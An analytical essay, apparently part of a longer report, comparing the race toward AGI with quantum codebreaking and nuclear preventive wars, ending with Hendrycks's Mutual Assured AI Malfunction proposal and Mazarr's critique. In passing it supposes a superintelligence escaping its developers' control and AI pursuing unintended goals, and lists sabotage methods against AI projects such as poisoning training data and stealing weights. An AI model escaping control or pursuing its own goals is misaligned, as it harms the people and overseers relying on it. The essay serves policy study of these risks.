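Suppose secrets must last 10 years, migration to new encryption takes 5, and a quantum computer that can break current encryption arrives in 8. Since 10 + 5 is greater than 8, some secrets are at risk, even though the migration finishes three years before the computer arrives. An enemy who intercepts a message today could read it two years before its secrecy is meant to end. For a message sent just before the migration finishes, the gap is almost seven years. To protect everything, the migration would have had to finish two years ago.

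Nobody knows *z*, but a government can still use the inequality. If the machine is equally likely to arrive at any time from 5 to 30 years from now, there is a 40 percent chance that it will arrive within 15 years and expose some of these secrets. If the migration took 10 years instead of 5, the chance would be 60 percent.

Replacing signatures is less urgent in this respect. A forger needs a working quantum computer while people still trust the old signatures, so *x* is zero for signatures that only have to be secure when they are used. A five-year migration starting now would then finish in time if the machine arrived in eight years.

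According to Kop and Federici, a US executive order of 22 June 2026 requires high-value federal systems to use new methods of exchanging keys by the end of 2030 and new digital signatures by the end of 2031. The order does not bind banks, utilities or hospitals. Google has set itself a deadline of 2029. Gidney supports a draft plan from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to discourage the old systems after 2030 and forbid them after 2035. He does not expect a large enough quantum computer by 2030, but writes that he prefers "security to not be contingent on progress being slow".

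If federal agencies meet the 2030 deadline and the machine arrives at the end of 2035, any message sent under the old encryption just before the deadline will be at risk if it has to stay secret for more than five years, as weapon designs and the names of spies often do.

### Why the defence may win, and why a codebreaker would hide

Lindsay argues that the threat from quantum computers may prevent itself, because people work harder on a defence as the threat becomes more believable. He compares it to the fear of bombers in the 1930s. In 1932, the British politician Stanley Baldwin said that the bomber would always get through, and fears like his encouraged Britain to build the air defences that won the Battle of Britain in 1940.

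The defence against quantum codebreaking is post-quantum cryptography, which runs on ordinary computers and relies on mathematical problems that no known quantum algorithm solves quickly. A state can therefore protect its secrets even if it loses the race to build a quantum computer.

Lindsay considered three possibilities. If the machine arrives before the migration is complete, the attacker can read current and old messages. If it arrives soon afterwards, current messages are safe, but some stored ones still matter. If it arrives after the last old secret has lost its value, the attacker gains nothing. For example, if the migration takes five years and secrets stay valuable for ten, the machine arrives before year 5 in the first case, between years 5 and 15 in the second, and after year 15 in the third. Lindsay thought the third case was by far the most likely.

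Events since 2020 have supported only part of this forecast. Żarski, Miszczak and colleagues (2026) report in *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* that NIST published its first three post-quantum standards in August 2024 and that major software already includes them. They find that new methods of exchanging keys add little overhead, while replacing signatures and protecting small devices with slow connections are harder. But Lindsay was writing when the best design needed 20 million qubits, and he thought it overly optimistic to expect a large quantum computer in less than ten years. The middle case now looks more likely than it did then, especially for organisations that delay switching to the new standards.

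The new encryption could also fail, because nobody has proved that the mathematical problems it relies on are hard for quantum computers, or even for ordinary ones. In July 2026, the designers of HAWK, a signature method that had survived two rounds of NIST's evaluation, withdrew it after researchers published an attack. Żarski and colleagues conclude that organisations should be able to quickly change their encryption again.

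Because a defence exists, a codebreaker has a strong reason to stay quiet. If a state announced that it could break RSA, its enemies would hurry to finish replacing it, and the state would lose its best source of new secrets. Britain hid its success against German codes for decades after the Second World War so that it could read other countries' messages in similar systems. The US Army decrypted some Soviet intelligence messages from the 1940s, but the Soviet Union discovered this and changed its system. The messages the Army had already collected remained useful for years.

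Lindsay doubts anyone could keep a quantum computer secret for long. Britain's wartime codebreakers employed many of the best computer scientists of their day, while today's leading quantum researchers mostly work for companies and universities that publicise their progress. Babbush and colleagues are less confident, and expect developers to share less as they get closer to a codebreaking machine. They also think latecomers could steal designs and catch up quickly. They suggest the world might first learn of such a machine from thefts of cryptocurrency. A spy agency would probably avoid stealing cryptocurrency, because that would warn everyone else.

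Babbush and colleagues also kept some of their methods secret. They published a mathematical proof that they had found efficient circuits for the attack, but not the circuits. According to Żarski and colleagues, an independent team openly published a design with comparable resource requirements in June 2026, less than three months later. Secrecy does not stop others from finding the same idea independently, although they would still need to build a quantum computer to use it.

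Coming first also matters less here than in many threshold races. If China and the United States have each stored the other's messages, the second to build a codebreaking machine can still read the messages it stored, though some will have lost their value by then. The more important race is between each attacker and the people replacing the encryption. A state that fears losing can therefore protect itself better by replacing its encryption faster than by trying to build the machine first.

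### How far AGI resembles a codebreaking machine

The comparison with AGI is weakest at the starting point, because AGI has no equivalent of Shor's algorithm. Engineers have known since 1994 what a quantum computer would have to do, so they could spend the next three decades working out how large it had to be. AI developers can predict fairly well how much better a larger model will be at predicting text, but not how large a model must be to do all of a scientist's work. In 2020, the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computing power it would take to train AI that could transform the economy, and the lowest and highest estimates from her different methods were more than a billion times apart. By comparison, estimates since 2019 of the number of qubits needed to break RSA-2048 run from about 20 million down to about 11,000, a factor of about 1,800, and differences in hardware and running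 time explain much of that range.

Success is also much easier to recognise in codebreaking than in AGI. Pappalardo and colleagues point out that anyone can check a factoring result by multiplying two numbers, and that no known ordinary method could factor such a large number in a reasonable time. A state could therefore prove that it had a quantum computer by factoring a number that its rival chose. To prove that it had AGI, a state would have to show that its system could do thousands of different jobs, and its rival could still argue that the jobs were too easy or that people had helped.

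A codebreaking machine would have comparatively narrow effects. It could undermine most public-key encryption and reveal military plans, but it would not build missiles or replace workers. It also would not break all encryption. The best known quantum attack on AES-128, a common method for encrypting messages once both sides share a key, takes about 18 billion billion steps, which must run one after another. AGI could affect weapons, factories, science and hacking at the same time. These areas might have separate thresholds, and AI might pass some of them years before anyone agreed to call it AGI.

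A defence in one area would therefore not be enough against AGI. Governments can repair software, hide submarines better and make essential services more resilient, but no single standard protects against everything AGI might do. They also can't test most of these defences against a system that doesn't exist. Cryptographers face a milder version of this problem, because they know what Shor's algorithm does and can choose mathematical problems it doesn't solve.

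The reasons for secrecy also differ. A codebreaking machine would lose much of its value once revealed because enemies would change their encryption, while a state that revealed AGI could still use it for research, production and weapons design. A company would have to reveal AGI to sell it. Still, a government might hide an AGI project to avoid sabotage or attack, or might exaggerate its progress to frighten a rival. A rival that saw no announcement could not safely conclude that there was no AGI, but it would be more likely to notice AGI's effects than to notice that someone was reading its encrypted messages.

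Quantum codebreaking is therefore good evidence that a gradually improving technology can have a sudden strategic effect. But the codebreaking threshold is sharp because of the mathematics of encryption, so it is weak evidence that AGI will have a sudden effect too. The closest AI equivalent is a specific task with a clear test of success, such as breaking into a well-defended network.

### Uncertainty about the dates

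Experts disagree widely about when a codebreaking quantum computer will arrive, even though the target is known. In January 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that very useful quantum computers were 15 to 30 years away, but he began to back away from that estimate two months later. IBM aims to have a fault-tolerant machine before 2030, meaning one that corrects its own errors well enough to run long calculations. Such a machine might still be too small to break codes.

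A simple calculation shows how the disagreement arises. Suppose the largest error-corrected computer has 500 physical qubits today. If the number doubles every year, it will reach 26,000 in just under 6 years and a million in about 11. If it doubles every two years, those times will be about 11 and 22 years. The earliest and latest of these dates are 16 years apart, although everybody agrees on what the machine has to do. The number of qubits is only a rough measure, since error rates and speed matter too.

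New designs can move the date as well. If the number of qubits doubles every year, a twentyfold reduction in the number required, like the one between 2019 and 2025, makes the machine possible just over four years sooner. Some forecasters expect better algorithms to speed up AI in the same way, but they can't say how many such improvements are left before AGI.

AGI forecasts also depend on what forecasters mean by AGI. The forecasting site Metaculus has two well-known questions about it. The first, on "weakly general" AI, requires a system to pass a fairly easy imitation test, do well on a school mathematics exam and a test of language understanding, and learn an old video game. The second is harder. It requires a system to succeed in a two-hour conversation with judges who are trying to expose it as a machine, score highly on tests of knowledge and programming, and assemble a complicated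 model car. Someone who expects robots to progress slowly could give a much later date for the second question without expecting any delay in AI that works on a computer.

The AI Futures Project has used a different milestone, the "superhuman coder", which is an AI that can do the programming work of an AI company's best engineers, but much faster and more cheaply. Its 2025 scenario *AI 2027* placed the arrival of this system in March 2027. Such a system could be important for an intelligence explosion long before it could assemble a model car or run a hospital.

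In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well experts predict events, asked participants when Nick Bostrom would say that AGI existed, instead of writing a detailed test for it. This gives the question a clear answer, but it makes the date depend partly on one philosopher's standards.

The wording of a question can change a forecast by decades. In a 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, thousands of AI researchers estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance by 2047. For machines being able to do every occupation, the 50 percent date was 2116. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. Many forecasts have changed since 2023, but the 69-year gap is a reason not to compare dates from differently worded questions.

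Metaculus forecasts when developers will publicly announce a general AI system. A system that a state built in secret would not count until the state announced it, just as a hidden codebreaking machine would not appear in any public record. The date that matters to a rival, when the system is built, could therefore be earlier than the forecast date.

Disagreements about when a machine will break RSA-2048 are mostly about engineering, and new measurements of error rates and logical qubits should narrow them. People who disagree about when AGI will arrive, by contrast, might expect exactly the same progress and still give different dates because they mean different things by the term. A government can avoid part of this problem by asking about the particular ability it fears. If it will take five years to secure its power grid against AI hackers, it needs to know whether AI will be able to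 attack the grid before then, regardless of whether anyone calls that AI an AGI.

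## When an approaching threshold leads to preventive attack

A government that expects a rival to gain a dangerous ability within a few years can use that time to strengthen its defences, or it can attack while it is still the stronger side. Such preventive attacks are harder to explain than they look, because war destroys things that both sides value. Two states that could foresee the result of a war would do better to agree on that result without fighting.

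### Why a rising state cannot buy off its rival

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, gives two main reasons why rational governments may still fight. First, each knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other does not, and has reason to bluff. The second reason is the commitment problem. A rising state would gladly promise not to exploit its future strength if that would prevent an attack now, but nobody can make it keep the promise later. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, from Political Violence at a Glance, explains that both states know such a promise would be worthless, even though both would prefer it to war.

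Suppose two states dispute something worth 1 in each of two periods and can divide it as they like. The declining state has a 60 percent chance of winning a war today. The winner would keep everything in both periods, and fighting would reduce the declining state's total by 0.15. War today is therefore worth 0.6 × 2 − 0.15, or 1.05, to the declining state.

If the declining state keeps the peace, it can get at most the whole good, worth 1, in the first period. What it gets in the second period depends on how well it could fight then. As in Fearon's model, the rising state sets the terms in the second period and offers the declining state just enough to make war not worth fighting.

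| | Chance of winning falls to 0.5 | Chance of winning falls to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of fighting tomorrow | 0.35 | −0.05 |
| Most the declining state can get today | 1 | 1 |
| What it gets tomorrow | 0.35 | 0 |
| Total from peace | 1.35 | 1.00 |
| Value of war today | 1.05 | 1.05 |

States can reach a bargain if power shifts modestly, but not if it shifts sharply. When the shift is sharp, the rising state could prevent the war by handing over 0.06 tomorrow, and it would lose far less that way than by fighting. But once tomorrow comes, it has no reason to hand it over.

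Fearon stresses that the declining state in this example attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even though it does not expect an invasion. He cites the historian A.J.P. Taylor's view that every war between Europe's great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war.

The example depends on who sets the terms. If the declining state could set them tomorrow, and war would also cost its rival 0.15, it could demand 0.25 even with only a 10 percent chance of winning. Peace would then be worth 1.25, and it would not attack. However, Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows that a large enough shift can cause war even if the declining state makes every offer. In his version the good lasts indefinitely, so getting all of it today is poor compensation for permanent weakness. If both states care a great deal about the future and the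 whole shift comes at once, the declining state is sure to fight when

fall in its chance of winning × (1 − share destroyed) > share destroyed

where the share destroyed is the fraction of the good's value that a war would use up. If war destroys 10 percent, a fall of just over 11 percentage points is enough. If it destroys 20 percent, the fall has to exceed 25 points. If war destroys half or more, no shift in power satisfies the condition, which helps to explain why nuclear powers are so reluctant to attack each other.

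The speed of the shift also matters, because a slow shift gives the rising state time to compensate its rival. Suppose war destroys a fifth of what the two states are fighting over, each state values next year's benefits 5 percent less than this year's, and the declining state's chance of winning falls from 60 to 10 percent at an even pace. Under Powell's assumptions, they can then reach a peaceful bargain if the decline takes seven years or more, but not if it takes six or less. A gradual race can therefore also cause a preventive war if the decline is big enough and the declining state is patient.

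Two states could in principle bargain over a monopoly on superintelligence, even though it can't be divided. Powell argues that indivisible prizes are not a separate cause of war, because the states could draw lots for the prize, with the same odds as war would give them, and avoid the losses of fighting. But the loser would have no reason to respect the draw, so the obstacle to a bargain is again a commitment problem.

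Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007), in *The Armed Peace*, object that the theory does not explain how fighting solves the commitment problem. In the example, war solves it because the winner keeps everything in both periods. If war settled only today's dispute and the rising state kept rising, fighting would be worth 0.6 − 0.15, or 0.45, to the declining state, which would do much better to accept 1.00 in peace. Whether real attacks settle more than the immediate dispute therefore matters as much as how sharply power is shifting.

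### When the rival's programme is hidden

Debs and Monteiro (2014) point out in *Known Unknowns* that when states gain power quickly, it is mostly by investing in weapons, not by getting richer. If a weapons programme is fully visible, a rival can deter the investment by threatening to attack, so nobody has to fight. But if the programme can be hidden, a state may try to finish the weapon before its rival finds out, and a rival that knows this may attack on suspicion alone.

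Suppose a hostile state's new weapon would do its neighbour 100 units of harm, while an attack that reliably prevented it would do the neighbour 20. The neighbour should attack if it thinks there is more than a 20 percent chance that the programme exists. If its estimates are accurate, three out of four attacks it makes at 25 percent confidence will hit a country that has no programme. If an attack worked only half the time, the neighbour would need to be more than 40 percent sure. Debs and Monteiro find that more effective preventive wars are more likely to hit states that are not arming, partly because the threat of such wars deters many states that would otherwise arm.

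New weapons also take time to affect the balance of power. In a reply on Duck of Minerva, a political science blog, David Lake calls this delay the key innovation in the model, because it gives the other side time to attack before the weapons take effect.

### Adding first strikes to the race for AGI

Root's paper applies similar reasoning to the United States and China. It starts with a game played once, which ends in mutual sabotage. Root then adds "wonder weapons" (destabilising weapons that an AGI breakthrough might produce), then repeated play, and finally preemptive strikes. Each addition makes competition more intense and the situation less stable.

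Repetition makes things worse even though the threat of future punishment can keep two rivals cooperating. That threat only works if the victim survives to carry it out. Fearon compares the problem to two gunslingers who both prefer peace to a duel but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. However long they expect to live in the same town, neither can plan to punish a shot that kills him. A wonder weapon could put states in the same position if it disarmed its victim.

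An attack is preemptive, rather than preventive, when the attacker believes its rival is about to strike. Fearon shows that no stable peace exists if the advantage of striking first is greater than the two sides' combined costs of war. Suppose war would cost each side 0.15 of the disputed good, or 0.3 together. If a state has a 70 percent chance of winning when it strikes first and a 30 percent chance when its rival does, the advantage is 0.4 and one side will always want to attack. If the chances are 60 and 45 percent, the advantage is 0.15 and the two can agree. Fearon doubts that a first-strike advantage has ever been large enough to cause a war by itself. Even in July 1914, when European leaders held extreme views about the value of attacking first, they did not reason that war was inevitable whatever they agreed. He thinks such advantages mainly leave less room for compromise when states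 already have another reason to fight.

In the last version of Root's model, the dangers of AGI accumulate, including misuse, the spread of dangerous systems and AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend. These shared dangers can give the two countries a reason to cooperate against the spread of AGI, just as shared dangers can give countries a reason to cooperate in Abraham and colleagues' model. Neither model shows that governments will recognise the shared danger before they act on their fear of each other.

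### The American nuclear monopoly, 1945–49

The history of nuclear weapons is the best available test of these theories, though it contains only a few cases. The first is the period when the United States alone had the bomb and expected the Soviet Union to get one. In July 1949, the Central Intelligence Agency estimated that the Soviet Union could test a bomb no earlier than mid-1950 and would most probably do so in mid-1953. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, less than two months after the estimate.

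Some American officers wanted a preventive war before that happened. The philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic energy. The United States instead offered the Baruch Plan in 1946, under which an international authority would take over dangerous nuclear work everywhere and the United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union would have had to accept inspections and stop its own programme first, trusting the Americans to disarm later, and it refused. President Truman publicly rejected preventive war in September 1950.

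The United States held back partly because its atomic monopoly was much weaker than it sounds. It had about 9 bombs in 1946, 13 in 1947 and 50 in 1948. In May 1949, a committee of officers led by General Hubert Harmon studied a planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities. The committee expected the attack to kill up to 2.7 million people and reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent. It did not expect the attack to make the Soviet Union surrender or to stop the Soviet army from advancing into western Europe.

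The first bomb was a sharp technical threshold, but an arsenal that could win a war had to be built gradually. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb before the United States had finished building such an arsenal. During the American monopoly, communists took power in Czechoslovakia with Soviet backing, and Soviet forces blockaded West Berlin for almost a year. American bombs may have discouraged something worse, such as an invasion of western Europe, but it is unclear whether Stalin ever intended one. To turn its lead into lasting dominance, the United States would have had to win a huge war and then police the Soviet Union for decades to stop it from trying again to build a bomb.

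### China's first bomb, 1963–64

American leaders considered attacking China more seriously. William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson's *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000) reconstructs these deliberations from declassified documents. In July 1963, President Kennedy had his envoy Averell Harriman sound out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, about stopping China's nuclear programme, by Soviet action or American action that Moscow would accept. Khrushchev was not interested. Officials also looked at air strikes and at sabotage by agents from Taiwan.

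Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, argued against an attack. He expected a small Chinese arsenal to change the balance of power very little, since the United States would remain vastly stronger, and he thought bombing would only delay the programme. In September 1964, President Lyndon Johnson and his advisers decided they would rather let China test a bomb than attack without provocation. China tested one on 16 October.

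Satellite photographs showed that the test site would be ready within about two months. But analysts doubted that China had enough material for a bomb, because they did not know that the enrichment plant at Lanzhou had been producing highly enriched uranium since January. An attack based on their assessment might have focused on the wrong buildings.

Restraint turned out well for the United States. China tested a hydrogen bomb in 1967, but it kept a small arsenal for decades and had no missile that could reach most of the American mainland until the early 1980s. By then, the two countries had been cooperating against the Soviet Union for about ten years. The test that Kennedy had feared was a real threshold, but power shifted slowly afterward, and when power shifts slowly, rivals can still reach a bargain. The Soviet Union also considered striking Chinese nuclear sites, during its border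 fighting with China in 1969. A Soviet diplomat asked how Washington would react, and the Nixon administration discouraged the idea.

### Osirak, 1981

On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad. Israel feared that Iraq would use the reactor to make plutonium for a bomb. It timed the attack to come before the reactor started up, the threshold after which bombing it could have spread radioactive material over the city. Experts disagreed about whether Iraq could have secretly diverted enough plutonium, because Iraq had accepted international inspections and French technicians were working at the site.

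The raid destroyed its target, but its effect on Iraq's chances of getting a bomb is disputed. In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues that Iraq had no organised weapons programme before the raid, and that the raid caused Saddam Hussein to start a secret one. The secret programme tried to enrich uranium, which was technically harder and took longer. Iraq still had no bomb when it lost the Gulf War in 1991, and the inspectors who arrived afterwards found a much larger effort than foreign governments had suspected. The war and the inspections ended the programme. The raid may have given Israel several more years, but it left a threat that was harder to detect.

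### Iraq, 2003

In 2003, the United States feared that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was close to resuming work on a nuclear one. An American intelligence estimate of October 2002 judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme and would probably have a bomb within the decade if not stopped. The State Department's analysts disagreed about the nuclear programme. International inspectors returned in November 2002 and had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme when the United States and its allies invaded in March 2003.

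The invasion removed Saddam, but there was no nuclear programme to destroy. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country afterwards, concluded that the programme had ended in 1991 and that Iraq had no significant stocks of chemical or biological weapons. The war and the violence that followed killed nearly 4,500 American troops and well over 100,000 Iraqi civilians.

Debs and Monteiro use this war as their main example of an attack on a state that was not arming. Saddam added to the uncertainty because he wanted Iran to think he might still have such weapons, and because he feared that inspectors would pass information about his defences to his enemies. But imperfect information explains only part of the decision. Lake argued in an earlier article that both governments deceived themselves and ignored evidence that did not fit their beliefs. The inspectors were reducing the uncertainty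 when the war began, and a government that only wanted to know whether the programme existed would probably have given them more time.

### Iran, 2025

By June 2025, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent. If enriched further to about 90 percent, the level used in weapons, that would have been enough for roughly ten bombs by the usual measure of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). This enrichment might have taken only weeks, but Iran would also have needed to build a working weapon. American intelligence agencies had said in March that Iran was not building one. Israel said Iran was getting dangerously close to having one.

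On 13 June, Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites and air defences and killed military commanders and nuclear scientists. On 22 June, American bombers dropped 14 of the largest conventional bunker-buster bombs on the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz, and a submarine fired cruise missiles at Isfahan. A ceasefire began two days later. Iranian authorities reported more than 1,000 deaths, and Iranian missiles killed around 30 people in Israel.

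The attacks badly damaged Iran's ability to enrich uranium, but estimates of the delay varied. An early American intelligence assessment put it at a few months, while the Pentagon later said it was closer to two years. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA in July. The United Nations restored sanctions in September, after Britain, France and Germany triggered the process. In November, the IAEA reported that it had been unable to check Iran's enriched uranium for five months. The attackers had gained time, but the outside world knew less about the enriched uranium, the most important material, than it had before the war. Under Debs and Monteiro's model, this uncertainty made later attacks based on suspicion alone more likely.

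Across these cases, governments attacked countries that had no nuclear weapons and limited means to retaliate. They refrained from attacking the Soviet Union and China, whose power was shifting more but who would have been far more dangerous to fight. This fits Powell's emphasis on how damaging a war would be. As a result, the record contains no example of one great power attacking another to stop a technology programme, which is the case that matters most for AI.

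### How AI differs from a weapons programme

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on LessWrong, applies Fearon's theory to superintelligence and finds a significant risk of war as one state nears it, mainly because of the commitment problem. The theory fits well if superintelligence brings a decisive strategic advantage, because an intelligence explosion would not allow the seven years that made a bargain possible in the earlier example.

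The United States and China are also much more dangerous targets than Iraq or Iran. An attack on either could lead to nuclear war, which would destroy far more than half of whatever they were fighting over. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that the threat to attack a rival's AI effort is not credible, because neither country could do enough damage without using nuclear weapons. Covert sabotage would be less risky but would probably achieve less. A state might still risk an attack if it thought waiting was just as deadly. Tan notes that in a nuclear standoff, a state that waits survives as long as its threat of retaliation is credible, whereas in the "suicide region" of the AGI race, waiting does not make a catastrophe less likely.

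An attacker would have trouble deciding when to strike. Inspectors can weigh enriched uranium and calculate how many bombs it would make, but they have no comparable measure of progress towards AGI. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* identifies this weakness in plans that rely on rivals noticing each other's progress. If suspicion is enough to justify an attack, as Debs and Monteiro find, then ordinary commercial data centres could become targets. An attacker that destroyed one might never learn whether its suspicion was correct, whereas inspectors in Iraq in 2003 could search for centrifuges and weapons.

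It would also be hard to do lasting damage to an AI programme. Iran's uranium was heavy, dangerous to move and slow to replace, whereas a model's weights fit on a few hard drives and a state could keep copies in many places. The researchers would still know how to train the next model. Data centres and chip factories are better targets, because they are expensive and take years to rebuild. But AI developers can rent computing power elsewhere or find algorithms that need less of it. After an attack, they would have good reason to work in secret and stop publishing, as Iraq's nuclear scientists did after Osirak.

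On the other hand, a short delay could be worth more in AI than in a nuclear programme if the attacker is close behind. Israel did not need to build anything during the years it gained from its 1981 attack, but an AI laboratory four months behind could use a six-month delay to take the lead. The attack that prevented one state from becoming dominant might then make the attacker dominant. The attacked state would know this and would have the same reason to strike back at the attacker's data centres before the delay ended.

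AI also earns money before it reaches any threshold. A secret bomb programme earns nothing, and a government can sometimes trade it for money or security. The data centres that might produce superintelligence also run services that companies and hospitals use every day. A state would lose much more by giving up these data centres than by giving up a bomb programme, so only a stronger threat would make it stop. Bombing the data centres would also hurt the attacker if its own firms bought those services or had lent the money to build the data centres.

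## How governments might respond when a rival nears advanced AI

A government that ruled out bombing its rival's data centres could still speed up its own AI programme, cut off the rival's supply of chips, secretly sabotage the rival's work, prepare its own country for trouble, or negotiate limits. Some of these options depend on the government seeing a threshold coming, but others would be worth choosing even if AI had no threshold.

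### Racing harder or denying chips

A government can accelerate without being sure that the race has a threshold. In the earlier example, a crash programme that raised a state's chance of coming first by ten percentage points was worth 1 in a gradual race and 10 in a threshold race. If the programme costs 4, a government should fund it once it thinks the chance of a threshold exceeds one in three. But a rival that sees the programme cannot tell whether it is a precaution or a bid for dominance.

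A government can also deny a rival chips without a visible threshold, but whether this is wise depends on when a threshold might come. Suppose the rival makes 20 units of AI chips a year and can import another 100. With imports, its own chip industry grows by 20 percent a year. Without them, its buyers have to use domestic chips, and the industry grows by 50 percent a year.

| Years from now | Yearly supply with imports | Yearly supply without imports |
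|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 | 20 |
| 3 | 135 | 68 |
| 5 | 150 | 152 |
| 7 | 172 | 342 |

A government that expects AI to become decisive within three years should stop selling chips to its rival. One that expects a long race might prefer to keep its rival dependent on imports. The growth rates are invented, and an embargo might help China's chip industry much less than this, since the United States and its allies also restrict the machines that make advanced chips. President Trump has made a version of the argument for selling. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he said in November that he wanted to sell China only older chips and would accept selling none, but that China would then make its own.

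Denial also needs enforcement. Hendrycks and colleagues would treat advanced chips like enriched uranium, mainly to keep them from terrorists and rogue regimes. Sellers would need a licence that named the buyer of each chip, and inspectors would check the chips' locations against the records. The chips could help verify where they are, because no signal travels faster than light. A chip that answers a signal from a known landmark within two thousandths of a second must be within 300 kilometres of it. Software built into the chip could shut it down if it left the permitted country.

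None of this stops a Chinese company from remotely renting time on a chip that stays in a permitted location. The US Commerce Department issued a rule against such remote access on 16 November 2026, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

### How Mutual Assured AI Malfunction would work

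Hendrycks and colleagues think rivals would sabotage any serious bid for superintelligence, and that this threat already exists whether or not governments have noticed it. They call the standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction that deters nuclear war. If a state builds a superintelligence, other states are in danger from the system if the state loses control of it, and from the state itself if it keeps control. Rivals therefore have a reason to stop the project without predicting which will happen, and a state that understands this should not start.

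The sabotage could take many forms. Hendrycks and colleagues arrange them on an escalation ladder, from the mildest to the most violent:

| Step | Examples |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading developers' messages, hacking their phones |
| Covert sabotage | Stealing model weights, spoiling training data, making chips fail more often |
| Overt cyberattack | Deleting code, disabling a data centre's cooling or power |
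| Physical attack | Striking a data centre or its power plant |
| Wider conflict | Attacking many data centres, threatening targets unrelated to AI |

They expect the lower steps to be enough. Insiders or hackers could quietly degrade a training run so that the finished model performed worse than its makers expected, much as the Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iran's centrifuges. Training is unpredictable even without interference, so the victim might blame bad luck.

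A state could try to protect its data centres by burying them, but Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that construction would then take three to five times as long and cost several hundred billion dollars in total. Rivals could also sabotage the site before it opened. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree not to fortify data centres at all, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences so that each stayed vulnerable to the other.

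The more a state expects to gain by winning, the more likely sabotage must be to deter it. Suppose a state gains 100 units by winning and loses 20 if its project is sabotaged. It will be deterred only if it thinks sabotage has more than an 83 percent chance of succeeding. If winning is worth only 10, as in a gradual race, a 34 percent chance is enough, although its rival would then have less reason to risk sabotage. So a sharp threshold gives rivals a reason to threaten sabotage but also gives the leader a reason to ignore the threat. Fear of losing control makes the leader easier to deter. If it thinks there is a 30 percent chance that its superintelligence will escape and do 100 units of harm, the project is worth only 40 even without sabotage, and a 67 percent chance of sabotage will deter it.

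### Red lines, hidden projects and escalation

A rival making this threat must also decide what would trigger an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI carries out AI research with no human involvement. That is easier to define than AGI, but a company could approach it gradually, as Anthropic's figures for AI-led research suggest. Waiting until AI led 100 percent of a company's research might be too late, but a rival that attacked at 50 percent would be starting a conflict based on the company's own estimate.

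One of the main objections Michael Mazarr of RAND raises in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* is that if nobody knows when the moment of danger has come, each side will watch the other with near paranoia, and a misreading could start a war.

Hendrycks and colleagues offer a partial answer. The threat of sabotage gives states a reason to let inspectors in, because a state that can show its data centre only runs consumer services has less to fear. The inspector could be an AI that examined the code on site and reported only whether the state was keeping to the rules. They admit that this is speculative. Each government would have to trust an inspector that the other might have tampered with, and somebody would still have to write the rules. But limiting what the inspector reveals fits the finding of Emery-Xu and colleagues that it can be dangerous for rivals to learn exactly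 how advanced each other's systems are.

A state could also spread its project over many sites, which adds to Mazarr's doubt that a non-nuclear attack could do enough damage. Hendrycks and colleagues would reply that physical strikes are probably unnecessary, and that a single unknown flaw in a phone or messaging program would let a spy into most AI companies. An attack might not need to destroy every site either. Disabling 70 percent of a project's computing power would stretch a six-month training run to 20 months.

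Sabotaging a country's AI chips does not delay its superintelligence project if the country has enough spare computing power. Suppose the project uses 30 percent of the country's AI chips and an attack disables 70 percent of the total. The government can assign all the surviving chips to the project, which then continues at its old speed, though companies and hospitals would lose their AI services. Sabotage works better against a country that has already committed most of its chips to the race.

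Timing the attack is harder. If automated research made progress ten times faster, and a rival took two months to notice and one month to prepare its attack, the project would have made two and a half years' worth of ordinary progress in that time. Mazarr points out that a state which reached superintelligence before anyone attacked could prevent the attack altogether. The faster the intelligence explosion, the earlier a rival would have to act and the less evidence it would have. MAIM therefore depends on a threshold sharp enough to alarm rivals, and on the project approaching it slowly enough for them to notice.

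The quiet methods are also a poor way to send a warning. A state that thinks its sabotaged training run failed by accident will try again, while a state whose run did fail by accident may blame its rival and retaliate. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to discuss the escalation ladder openly so that each knows the other is ready to act and neither misreads a minor attack as the start of a major one. They also propose building large data centres far from cities so that a physical attack would kill fewer people. These measures reduce the danger, but they require a government to admit, at least in private, that it plans to sabotage its rival's companies.

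Mazarr disagrees most deeply with the nuclear comparison. Mutual assured destruction kept the peace because each side could retaliate after any attack, so neither gained by striking first. Under MAIM, states have to be able and willing to strike first. Hendrycks and colleagues think the two are similar because shared vulnerability discourages bids for dominance in both. Mazarr seems right about the mechanism. A nuclear threat succeeds if neither side attacks, and a government can wait until it is certain that an attack has happened before it responds, whereas a government relying on MAIM has to act before the harm occurs, on evidence that may be wrong.

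Even a failed bid for superintelligence could cause a crisis. In one scenario that Hendrycks and colleagues describe, an American project pulls ahead of China and keeps control of its AI, but never reaches superintelligence. The global balance of power hardly changes, yet China treats the attempt as a severe escalation.

### Restraint and resilience

Mazarr proposes an alternative that he calls Resilient Equilibrium. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps and at different times in different fields, so that neither country faces one moment of total defeat. On that view, the more likely danger is a series of separate emergencies, such as a terrorist group designing a pathogen or an AI system attacking a power grid, and destroying the other country's data centres would not remove it. His strategy has four parts:

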